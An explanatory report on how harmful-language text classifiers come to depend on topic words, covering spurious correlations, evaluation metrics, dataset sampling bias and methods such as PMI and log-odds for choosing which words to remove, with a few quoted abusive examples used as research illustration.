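# Topic-independence in harmful-language classifiers: what happens when topic words are removed

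## What it means for a classifier to depend on topic

People post far more online than human moderators can read, so platforms use software, much of it text classifiers, to pick out the posts most likely to do harm. A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". It learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, and it can learn the wrong pattern. If most of the abusive examples are about football, the classifier may treat football as a sign of abuse. A classifier is topic-independent to the degree that its performance does not depend on words that only show what a text is about, and that it still performs well on subjects absent from its training examples.

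### How a classifier learns from words

Developers usually divide a collection of labelled texts into a training set and a test set, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to the training set, and the developers then run it on the held-back test set and compare its labels with the human ones. Both sets normally come from the same collection and share its oddities, so a classifier that learns those oddities will score higher on the test.

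Two kinds of classifier recur in this field. The simpler one is logistic regression on a bag of words, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, define as the unordered set of words in a text with a count for each. Training gives every word *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, positive if the word counts towards the label and negative if it counts against. For a new text the classifier multiplies each word's count *x*ᵢ by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability:

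z = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the probability is above 0.5, the text gets the label.

The other kind is a fine-tuned transformer, a neural network that takes account of word order and how each word relates to those around it. Developers first train the network on large amounts of raw text and then on labelled examples, an approach that *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes as the leading one of its period. Google's BERT is the standard example. BERT has no single weight for "football" that researchers could look up, which is one reason they delete the word and see how the score changes.

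### Abuse, conflict and topic words

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) groups about twenty overlapping terms, from flaming to cyberbullying, as "online conflictual language". *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses "toxic speech" for much the same range. Harmful language is a plainer umbrella term for text that is abusive, hateful, toxic or threatening.

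Most of the relevant datasets label abusive language, which is text that insults, demeans or attacks a person or group. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) distinguishes explicit abuse, which contains an abusive word such as "scum", from implicit abuse, which works through sarcasm, jokes or stereotypes. One of its implicit examples is "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman". No word in it is an insult, so a classifier that relies on single words has little evidence to use except the topic.

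Online conflict is open disagreement or hostility in a conversation, whether or not it is abusive. Canute, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Online Conflict*, count any opposing ideas, arguments or attitudes as conflict, so two people arguing over a pipeline without insults are still in conflict. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, reserve the word "criticism" for objections that neither cast the opponent as an enemy nor disparage them personally. People find such distinctions hard to apply. Pournaki and Olbrich independently labelled 1,000 German tweets using the same codebook and disagreed on 256 of them before settling the differences in discussion. Such labels are judgements, and a classifier would make some errors on them even if topic played no part.

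A topic word shows what a text is about and is not itself abusive, such as "football", "pipeline" or a celebrity's name. When Canute and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Twitter arguments, "smith" was among the words with very large weights, because some of the arguments were about Will Smith's slap at the Oscars. An identity term names a social group, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "gay". The two can be hard to separate in real data. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), an automatic grouping of words from Wikipedia comments put "gay" in the same topic as "team", "football" and "match".

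### Two posts about one commentator

Of two invented posts about the same person, "That football commentator is brainless" is abusive and "That football commentator was superb" is harmless. A hypothetical bag-of-words classifier, trained on a dataset full of attacks on football commentators, has these weights: "commentator" 1.5, "football" 1.2, "brainless" 1.0, "superb" −0.4, every other word zero, and a constant of −1.5. The table adds a third post on a subject that the training data did not cover, and shows the scores that the same weights give once the topic words are removed.

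| Post | Probability of abuse, all words | Probability of abuse, topic words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| That football commentator is brainless | 0.90 (flagged, correct) | 0.38 (missed) |
| That football commentator was superb | 0.69 (flagged, wrong) | 0.13 (passed, correct) |
| That chef is brainless | 0.38 (missed) | 0.38 (missed) |

The classifier catches the abusive football post largely because it is about football. For the same reason it flags the praise, and it misses the identical insult to a chef. (Deleting words from a finished classifier, as here, is harsher than what Wiegand and colleagues did. They took the words out of the training texts too, so that their classifier could learn to lean on whatever was left.)

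The link between "football" and abuse in this example is a spurious correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky found that researchers use the term for links that exist for no apparent reason, for links that do not carry over to new contexts, and even for every link between a single word and a label. The second meaning is the one that matters for topic, where a spurious correlation holds in the dataset but not in the wider use intended for the classifier.

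Counting how often words and labels occur together is not enough to identify such links. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word would not change the label, and concludes that telling which correlations are dangerous requires domain knowledge. If "tennis" replaced "football" in both posts, for example, one would still be an insult and the other praise.

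*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, which a good classifier should ignore, from features that even an ideal reader needs but that do not determine the label on their own. "Football" is irrelevant in this sense, but identity terms such as "Muslims" often are not. One of the implicitly abusive posts that Wiegand and colleagues quote accuses Muslims of marrying children, and without the name of the group nobody could tell whom it attacks. A classifier needs the word to interpret such a post, but it cannot usefully flag every post that contains it.

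### Reading a score

How much a classifier seems to lose without its topic words depends on the score used, and some scores can be misleadingly high. Suppose a test set has 100 conversations, 85 with conflict and 15 without. This is close to the proportion in Canute and colleagues' test set, where 602 of 716 conversations (84 percent) contain conflict. A confusion matrix compares the classifier's labels with the human ones.

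| | Humans: conflict | Humans: no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: conflict | 80 | 6 |
| Classifier: no conflict | 5 | 9 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, here 89 percent. Precision and recall concern one class at a time. Precision is the share of the classifier's "conflict" labels that are right, 80 out of 86, or 93.0 percent. Recall is the share of the real conflicts that the classifier finds, 80 out of 85, or 94.1 percent. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of them than an ordinary average would:

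F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives an F1 of 93.6 for the conflict class, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the no-conflict class, precision is 9 out of 14 and recall is 9 out of 15, so F1 is 62.1. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, (93.6 + 62.1) / 2, or about 77.8.

The majority baseline is the score of a rule that ignores the text and always gives the most common label, which here is "conflict".

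| | Accuracy | F1, conflict | F1, no conflict | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 89.0 | 93.6 | 62.1 | 77.8 |
| Always "conflict" | 85.0 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 45.9 |

An F1 of 93.6 is only 1.7 points higher than that of a baseline that gives every text the same label. Under macro F1, the gap is 32 points. The baseline's F1 also depends on which class is scored. In one of the Twitter datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, 14.1 percent of the posts are abusive. Always answering "not abusive" there would give an accuracy of about 86 percent but an F1 of zero for abuse. Readers therefore need to know which class an F1 score measures and how common that class is.

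Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that accuracy depends on the mix of classes in a dataset, and that macro F1 partly depends on it too. Suppose the invented classifier still finds 94.1 percent of conflicts and clears 60 percent of the rest, but conflicts make up 15 cases in 100 instead of 85. False alarms then outnumber correctly identified conflicts, F1 for conflict falls from 93.6 to about 45, and macro F1 falls from 77.8 to about 60. Harmful posts are much rarer on a platform than in most training datasets, so a published score can overstate performance in use even where topic causes no errors.

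Opitz also found a different formula called macro F1, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Scores from the two formulas can differ by as much as 50 points. It is therefore safest to compare drops (the score on the full text minus the score with the chosen words removed) within a single paper, where the formula and the mix of classes stay the same.

### A lower score and a wrong answer

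People often confuse the claim that a classifier scores lower without topic words with the claim that topic words cause it to make mistakes. Wiegand and colleagues have evidence for both, from separate experiments on a collection of 16,165 tweets in which discussion of women as football commentators very often came with sexist remarks.

To test how the score depends on topic words, Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 of them, including "announcer", "commentator", "football" and "sport", then trained and tested the classifier on the remaining text. F1 fell by 5.77 points, from 80.49 to 74.72. Taken alone, this result means that the topic words had helped the classifier because they indicated the correct label more often than not in that collection.

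The team ran the classifier, with its full vocabulary, on 500 further tweets from outside the collection that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70 percent of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5 percent to be abusive. At least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were therefore wrong.

Whether a classifier scores lower without topic words and whether it makes topic-driven mistakes are separate questions. If arguments about a subject really are more abusive wherever they occur, the subject is a fair clue, and a classifier that uses it will score lower without it. A classifier can also show no drop and still make topic-driven mistakes, because words that nobody removed, such as "stadium" or "referee", can indicate the topic as "football" did.

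A classifier that depends on topic flags harmless posts about heated subjects, as happened with most of the football tweets. Canute and colleagues regard the over-policing of certain communities and topics as a danger in its own right. Such a classifier also gives less protection to people who are abused over subjects missing from its training data, like the chef in the invented example. Balayn and colleagues trace part of this failure to collecting training posts by keyword, which leads the classifier to associate abuse with particular words and leaves out abuse in coded language.

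A classifier can score much lower on new data than on the data it was built on. Balayn and colleagues cite a classifier with an F1 of 70 on its own test set and 21.1 on another dataset. In tests by Wiegand and colleagues, a classifier trained on the football-heavy tweets scored 80.5 on that collection, 61.2 on comments from Wikipedia and 60.9 on a Twitter collection much closer to a random sample. Not all of the drop should be attributed to topic, because datasets also differ in platform, in how annotators understood the label and in who wrote the posts. Two accounts produced more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets in the football-heavy collection.

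### The precedent in authorship attribution

Researchers trying to identify who wrote a disputed text met the same problem earlier, since a program meant to recognise an author's style may instead recognise the author's favourite subjects. Stamatatos (2017), in *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion*, kept only the most frequent English words and replaced the letters of all others with asterisks, which leaves grammar, punctuation and word length visible. On opinion articles from *The Guardian*, with training and test texts on different subjects, this raised the average accuracy of a method based on short strings of characters from 66.2 to 75.1 percent. On newswire stories whose authors each kept to their own subjects, accuracy fell from 80.6 to 78.2 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. *POSNoise* (2020) replaces each topic word with a grammatical tag such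 as "noun" or "verb". These studies mask topic words to make classifiers more accurate on new subjects. Wiegand and colleagues deleted topic words to measure how much a classifier's score depended on them, so they looked for a drop in the score on the original subjects.

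## How topic words come to predict the label

Topic words usually come to predict abuse because of how researchers collect their data. Abusive posts are rare. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets sampled at random from one day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful. For Kenya, three annotators labelled the same 20,000 tweets, and by majority vote only 31 were hateful, far too few to train a classifier.

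Abuse is rare on online platforms, so dataset makers search for it. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examined 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7 percent of the content was abusive, compared with probably less than 1 percent on the platforms. Researchers reach such figures by focused sampling, which means collecting posts by keyword, page, user or event. A milder method starts with random posts and adds others that are likely to be abusive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that the makers of one Wikipedia dataset found personal attacks in only 0.9 percent of 37,000 random comments, so they added 78,000 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked.

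Each of these shortcuts captures some kinds of abuse more than others. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a short collection period can tie a dataset to one event. They also note that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so a classifier may learn right-wing styles of speech along with hate.

Topic words come to predict the label when a dataset mixes topics that have different shares of abuse. Searching by topic isn't enough to cause this. If every post in a dataset mentions football, the word "football" doesn't help tell abusive posts from harmless ones. But suppose a researcher searches for posts about a cooking show and about a video game dispute, and keeps 1,000 of each. Annotators mark 600 of the cooking posts and 100 of the gaming posts as abusive. A rule that flags every cooking post and no gaming posts is then right about 1,500 of the 2,000 posts, even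 though it ignores insults. Its F1 for abuse is about 71, while a majority baseline, which labels every post harmless, scores zero. Yet perhaps 1 percent of all posts about the show on the platform are abusive.

The dataset of tweets about football commentators and other subjects, described in the previous section, shows a similar pattern. Wiegand and colleagues observed that its search term "WomenAgainstFeminism" is associated with abusive tweets and its search term "gamergate" with harmless ones.

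### Six datasets compared

Wiegand and colleagues compared six widely cited datasets. Five are known by their first authors' names, and the sixth, Kaggle, is an enlarged version of the Wikipedia dataset named after a competition website. They reduced every labelling scheme to "abuse" and "no abuse" and ran the FastText classifier on each dataset. They divided each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

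The team also estimated how much of the abuse is explicit by counting abusive posts that contain at least one word from a list of abusive words. In the table, "boosted random" means random posts with extra abuse added, and "focused" means the dataset makers chose the search terms, pages or subjects from the start.

| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
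| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | Boosted random | 64.7 | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | Focused | 51.3 | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | Focused | 44.4 | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | Focused | 32.7 | 70.4 |

Explicit abuse should be easier to detect, because single words can identify it. In five of the datasets, F1 does fall as the explicit share falls. The exception is Waseem, the football dataset, whose explicit share lies between those of Warner and Kumar. That would suggest an F1 of about 71, but the classifier scored 80.5. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the higher score to bias in the data, which could let the classifier detect implicit abuse by recognising its usual subjects or authors.

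The explicit shares are rough estimates. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) applied the same word list to a sample of the Kaggle comments and found a listed word in 91 percent of the abusive comments but also in 77 percent of the harmless ones. Three native speakers who checked a shorter version of the list rejected entries such as "aloof" and "gossip". Wiegand and colleagues needed only the order of the datasets to be right, and they checked a sample of posts by hand and concluded that it was. Still, an unexpectedly high score in one of the six datasets is a reason to examine how that dataset was created, and other researchers have done so in some detail.

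### Inside the Waseem and Hovy dataset

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy first searched manually for common slurs and terms about minorities. From the results they picked out words that often appeared in hateful tweets and a few prolific users. They then collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them as sexist, racist or neither.

None of their 17 search terms is about sport. One of them, "MKR", stands for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose viewers often made sexist remarks about the female contestants. Accounts differ on what the sexist tweets are mainly about. Wiegand and colleagues describe a high proportion of tweets on women in sport, but give no count. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) relates most of the sexist tweets to debates over the cooking show. Klubička and Fernández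 (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that about 13.6 percent name the show in a hashtag or account name. This is a minimum for tweets about the show, since people can discuss it without tagging it.

These accounts are compatible if there are fewer sport tweets but a larger share of them are labelled abusive. The ten most common words in the sexist tweets include the show's hashtag but no sport words. A less common word can still be a strong clue to the label, though. According to Wiegand and colleagues, "football" and "commentator" occur almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

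The tweets are even more concentrated by author than by subject. Two accounts wrote most of the sexist tweets, and Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account wrote 99 percent of the racist ones. When Klubička and Fernández downloaded the tweets still available in 2017, they found 1,927 racist tweets from one account, and 1,320 and 964 sexist tweets from two others. Together these three accounts wrote 83 percent of all the hateful tweets in their copy. Klubička and Fernández conclude that the racist tweets came from five Twitter users and cannot support general claims about racism.

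Author and topic are hard to separate in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. One account wrote nearly all the racist tweets. It had an anti-Islam screen name and wrote mainly about Islam, so a classifier that learned to associate Islam with racism would also be recognising one person's tweets. Waseem and Hovy also collected harmless tweets that mention Muslims, including one that argued against banning Muslims from entering a country, and they noted a "sampling effect" in the subjects of both hateful classes. Two later research teams gave classifiers information about who wrote each tweet and reported good results, but both tested only on this dataset.

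The labelling rules may have further strengthened the link between topic and label. One of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria counts an ambiguous tweet as offensive if its author has an offensive screen name and its topic meets one of the other criteria, so the topic is part of the reason for the label. An outside reviewer also disagreed with the researchers about some tweets on the cooking show, including "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR", which they had labelled as sexist.

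Klubička and Fernández found the retweet marker "RT" in about 30 percent of the hateful tweets, and some of these quote an abusive message to object to it. Because the objection and the abuse share a subject and a label, training on these tweets also makes a classifier more likely to rely on the subject and less likely to use what the writer says about it.

### Topic in the harmless posts

A topic word can also count as evidence that a post is harmless. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko examined about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that annotators had labelled "toxic" or "normal". They sorted the comments into 20 topics without using the labels, by means of a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They read each topic's main words and judged eleven topics to be specific to Wikipedia, with words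 such as "page", "edit", "article" and "copyright".

Those eleven topics cover 54 percent of all comments, including 58 percent of the normal ones but only 18 percent of the toxic ones. By these figures, about 3 percent of comments on Wikipedia's own business are toxic, compared with about 17 percent of the rest. A classifier can therefore score better on this dataset by treating "edit" as a sign that a comment is normal, but that would help little on a platform where users don't edit articles.

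The researchers also trained a classifier only on comments from the eleven topics and ran it on tweets. It flagged many ordinary tweets as toxic because they did not resemble the editing talk that made up nearly all its harmless training examples. When the researchers removed the normal editing comments, which were more than half of all normal comments, from the full training set, macro F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 89 and performance on tweets improved slightly.

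The Wikipedia dataset combines random comments with comments from blocked users. It was not built by searching for comments about editing, but many of its harmless comments are about editing because Wikipedia users often discuss it. Random sampling from one website can therefore still produce topic bias if the site's users favour one harmless subject.

### Separating the sampling method from the source

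The six datasets come from different platforms, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in F1 is due to sampling. Razo and Kübler tried to find out by applying both sampling methods to the same source. They drew three random samples of 20,000 posts from the Kaggle comments, then three more in which every post contained a word such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They did the same with 1.8 million posts from Civil Comments, a commenting platform, and trained a classifier on each sample.

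On the Wikipedia comments, F1 for abuse was 65.6 with random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On Civil Comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Wiegand and colleagues also found lower scores on most of the focused datasets. In macro F1, the measure they used, the gap between sampling methods is 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments. The gap between the two sources is much larger, at 16.4 points with random sampling. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method.

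That conclusion is about how difficult a dataset is and does not rule out topic bias. Razo and Kübler kept the harmless posts that matched their search words along with the abusive ones, so those words were less likely to appear mostly under one label. In an extreme version, they kept only Civil Comments posts that mention "Trump", so the name itself could give no clue to the label. F1 for abuse was 38.9, ten points higher than with the wide list of topics. However, 13.6 percent of the "Trump" posts were abusive, compared with 9.3 percent for the wide list, and a larger share of abuse tends to raise F1 by itself.

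### When the search fixes the sentence pattern

A search can also limit the range of sentence structures in a dataset. In 2022 Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer published a dataset of implicit abuse. They had searched Twitter for sentences in which an identity group is the subject of a negative verb, such as "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms." Implicit abuse has few telltale words, so it is hard to collect without searching for a pattern of this kind. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) asked whether classifiers trained on these sentences could recognise hate against identity groups in tweets with no fixed pattern.

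They trained three standard classifiers on the patterned sentences and tested them on both kinds of text. They then added a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data and tested on the rest. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Classifier | Patterned sentences | Varied tweets | Varied tweets, some also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
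| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

The patterned sentences concern only gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, so the classifiers might have failed because other groups were unfamiliar. Parent and colleagues therefore scored these four groups separately from the others. Naive Bayes scored 65.3 on the four familiar groups and 57.4 on the rest. Unfamiliar groups explain some of the loss, but even on the familiar ones the classifier scored about eight points lower than on the patterned sentences.

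Parent and colleagues attribute the remainder to a syntactic bias, meaning the single sentence pattern. Their evidence is indirect. Adding varied tweets led to an improvement, which fits a syntactic bias but would also fit a difference in vocabulary or labelling. Different teams had annotated the two datasets, perhaps with different ideas of what counts as hate, and nobody tested whether the classifiers failed when the same sentences were rewritten in other patterns.

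### Subjects that do attract more hostility

Some links between topic and abuse exist outside the datasets. Klubička and Fernández cite figures showing that about 10.7 percent of reader comments on Yahoo news articles in 2014 and 2015 were abusive, compared with 3.4 percent on finance articles. A classifier for Yahoo comments that rated those on news articles as slightly more likely to be abusive would be using a real difference.

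Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, looked for such differences on a larger scale, in 1.5 million Reddit comments on 80 topics in six languages. Politics and world news had the highest shares of toxic comments overall, and politics and sport ranked high in four of the six languages. Other toxic topics varied more by language, and in German they included cryptocurrency, travel and cars.

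These rankings call for some caution because Tufa and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it contained any word from a set of lists. They accepted many false alarms in order to miss as few toxic comments as possible. Native speakers labelled a sample of about 1,500 comments and judged only 17 percent of the flagged ones toxic. The lists also include words that only express negative sentiment, which people may well use more often when discussing politics or bad news, whether or not they attack anyone.

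The HateDay tweets give firmer evidence because they were sampled at random, not by keyword, and people labelled them. Hate that day was unevenly spread across targets. Attacks on political groups made up 66 percent of hateful tweets in German, and attacks on religious groups, mostly Muslims, made up 41 percent in India. Tonneau and colleagues found that academic datasets often have a different mix of targets. For two-thirds of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common in the random tweets than in the datasets, while religious hate tended to be less common. Classifiers did better where the targets in the datasets matched those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76), and the amount of labelled data had no significant relation to performance. The size of that correlation is uncertain because there were only twelve samples, some with very few hateful tweets.

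The strength of the link between a topic and the label also matters. Even on Yahoo's news articles, nearly nine in ten comments were not abusive, so the subject was at best weak evidence of abuse. In the Warner dataset, by contrast, almost 80 percent of the 256 uses of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. Jewish people are a real target of abuse online, but a classifier trained on those proportions would learn to treat almost any mention of them as an attack.

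## Choosing which words to remove

The result of a word-removal test depends on which words are removed. If the list is too short, other clues to the topic remain in the text. If it includes insults such as "brainless", the classifier's score drops because real evidence of abuse is gone. Researchers want to remove words that predict the label only because they show what a text is about. No formula finds exactly these words. Some formulas find words associated with the label and others find words associated with the topic, so people have to sort the results by hand.

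### Words that go with the label

The usual starting point is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, define it for a word *t* and a class *c* as

PMI(*t*, *c*) = log [ p(*t*, *c*) / (p(*t*) × p(*c*)) ]

The ratio inside the brackets is the share of abuse among posts with the word, divided by the share of abuse in the whole dataset. Logarithms to base 2 give the PMI in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero. In the Warner dataset, 14.3 percent of all posts are abusive, and almost 80 percent of the uses of "Jew" are in abusive posts. If each use counts as one post, the PMI of "Jew" is log₂(0.80 / 0.143), or about 2.5 bits.

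Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word is associated with abuse, but not the reason for the association. Wiegand and colleagues used it to rank the words in two datasets. They chose both datasets from Twitter so that a difference between platforms could not explain the result.

| Dataset | Ten words with the highest PMI, highest first |
|---|---|
| Founta | bitch, the n-word (plural form), motherfucker, fucking, the n-word, idiot, asshole, fuck, fuckin, pussy |
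| Waseem and Hovy | commentator, comedian, football, announcer, pedophile, mankind, sexist, sport, outlaw, driver |

All ten Founta words are insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy list, "pedophile" is the only word people ordinarily use as an insult. The most predictive words in the Warner dataset also include topic words, such as "CBS" and "Hollywood", because of the antisemitic belief that Jews control the American media.

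PMI also favours rare words. A word that occurs only once, in an abusive post, gets the highest possible score, which in the Warner dataset is log₂(1 / 0.143), or 2.8 bits. It would outrank "Jew", which has roughly 200 abusive uses. *Competency Problems* (2021) notes that researchers have handled this with arbitrary cutoffs, and proposes a single statistical test that accounts for both a word's frequency and its link to the label. The maximum score also varies between datasets. In Waseem and Hovy's, where 35.3 percent of posts are abusive, no word can score above 1.5 bits, so it makes sense to compare rankings across datasets but not raw scores.

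Log-odds with a prior is a more careful measure. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed it to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. Applied to abuse, it compares the odds of a word in abusive posts with its odds in harmless ones, after adding some imaginary prior uses of the word to both counts. The prior can reflect how common the word is in general text. Let *y* be the word's count in one class, *n* the total number of words in that class, *α* the prior count for the word and *α*₀ the prior count for all words together. Then, with subscripts for abusive and harmless posts:

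δ = log [ (*y*ₐ + *α*) / (*n*ₐ + *α*₀ − *y*ₐ − *α*) ] − log [ (*y*ₕ + *α*) / (*n*ₕ + *α*₀ − *y*ₕ − *α*) ]

variance ≈ 1 / (*y*ₐ + *α*) + 1 / (*y*ₕ + *α*), and *z* = δ / √variance

Dividing by the square root of the variance penalises words with little evidence behind them. Suppose the abusive posts and the harmless posts each total 10,000 words, and the prior adds 1,000 words to each set, including 1 occurrence of "football" and 0.1 of "lasagne".

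| Word | Uses in abusive posts | Uses in harmless posts | PMI (bits) | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lasagne | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| football | 150 | 50 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

PMI and the plain log-odds both rank "lasagne" first, based on three uses, while *z* puts "football" far ahead. A minimum count is a cruder way to limit the influence of rare words. *Predicting Anti-Asian Hateful Users on Twitter during COVID-19* (2021) combines both methods, taking its prior from random tweets and dropping words used fewer than ten times. Monroe and colleagues object that a threshold alone removes the worst cases without solving the problem, because the words just above it then fill the top of the list.

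Like PMI, log-odds finds words associated with the label, whether or not they indicate a topic. Monroe and colleagues limited this by first sorting the speeches by topic, then comparing the parties within one topic. On abortion, they found that Republicans talked about babies and Democrats about women and their right to choose, which reflects how each party argued. Without that step, topic words can dominate the list. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) applies log-odds to 17.4 million Japanese posts on X, 6.4 percent of which a classifier had labeled as ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). Words more typical of ragebait include "women", "vaccine" and "China", while "cute" and "photo" are more typical of the rest. If the classifier depended on topic, the list would partly reflect its mistakes.

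Both measures can also rank words by how strongly they are associated with harmless posts. A list drawn only from the words most associated with abuse, like the list of topic words Wiegand and colleagues removed, leaves in words such as "edit" on Wikipedia, which help a classifier recognise harmless subjects.

### Words that go with the topic

Another approach ignores the label and looks for words typical of each subject. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes a widely used way to do this. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the texts into clusters, each of which counts as a topic. Finally, a formula called class-based TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) picks out the words typical of each cluster:

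*W*(*t*, *c*) = *f*(*t*, *c*) × log(1 + *A* / *f*(*t*))

Here *f*(*t*, *c*) is the number of times word *t* occurs in cluster *c*, *f*(*t*) is its count across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in one cluster and rare elsewhere. In a toy corpus with one cluster about football and one about cooking, each 100 words long, *A* is 100. If "football" occurs eight times in the first cluster and never in the second, its weight in the first is 8 × log(1 + 100/8), or 20.8 with natural logarithms.

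| Word | Uses, football | Uses, cooking | Weight, football | Weight, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football | 8 | 0 | 20.8 | 0 |
| chef | 0 | 6 | 0 | 17.2 |
| brainless | 3 | 3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| the | 10 | 10 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The weight of "the" is high because there are only two clusters. With twenty clusters of the same kind, "the" would occur 200 times in all, and its weight in each cluster would fall to about 4.

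The insult "brainless" gets a low weight because people use it equally in both topics. If all six uses were in the football cluster, it would score 17.2 there and look like a football word. This can easily happen in a dataset where most of the abuse concerns one subject, the kind that most needs testing. The formula also picks out words for topics that have no link to abuse. Researchers can narrow the list to words that rank high on both a topic measure and a label measure, but they still have to check it for insults.

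The simplest list of words to remove is the set of search terms used to collect the dataset, because it requires no calculation. Search terms are tied to the topic by design, and some, such as Waseem and Hovy's "WomenAgainstFeminism", are also tied to the label. This list misses subjects that nobody searched for, so it would leave "football" in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

### Words the classifier relies on

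Researchers can also use a trained classifier to choose words. In a logistic regression, they can inspect each word's weight, which is how "smith" stood out in Canute and colleagues' data. In a transformer, they can use attention weights, which control how much each word in a text contributes when the network processes another. Averaging these over many posts gives a ranking of words that may include both insults and topic words. The ranking is weak evidence of what determines the label, because later parts of the network can reduce the influence of a word that received a lot of attention.

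Attribution methods estimate each word's effect on the output more directly. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied several of these methods to a classifier trained on 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They excluded words in a hate-speech lexicon and looked at which other words mattered most in the tweets the classifier got wrong. One ranking consisted of "you", "the" and punctuation marks, and another included "white" and "trash". A classifier can evidently rely on features that are neither abusive nor about any topic, and removing topic words would not reveal this.

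### Sorting the list by hand

Whichever formula is used to list the words, someone has to decide which of them are unrelated to abuse. Wiegand and colleagues took the 100 words with the highest PMI and chose 25 that they "thought bear no relation towards abusive language". They acknowledge that the cutoff of 100 was arbitrary and that more such words rank below it.

Ramponi and Tonelli measured how closely two people agree on such decisions. They calculated PMI separately for hate speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, then averaged the rescaled scores. Two annotators with a background in linguistics and experience of working against hate speech saw the top 200 items, with five example posts for each, and marked whether each item was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority identity. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement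 and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards. Some disagreements were slips, while others came from ambiguous fragments, since BERT splits rare words into pieces, or from real differences over what a word conveys. Even experts working from the same ranking would therefore produce somewhat different lists.

Their decisions sort the words into four groups. A word is "authentic" if they expect it to indicate hate speech on any platform, and "spurious" if they do not.

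| | Related to a minority identity | Not related to one |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs, including reclaimed ones | swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious | "muslim", "woman", "nigerian" | "people", "streets", "Trump" |

The bottom right group is the closest to topic words, but few of its highest-ranked members identify a subject. Apart from word endings, these are "people", "country", "anti", "illegal", "bunch" and "kids". This may be partly because Ramponi and Tonelli deliberately chose datasets that were not collected by keyword. Averaging across platforms also lowers the rank of words that matter on only one platform, and those may be the words of most interest in a test of a single dataset.

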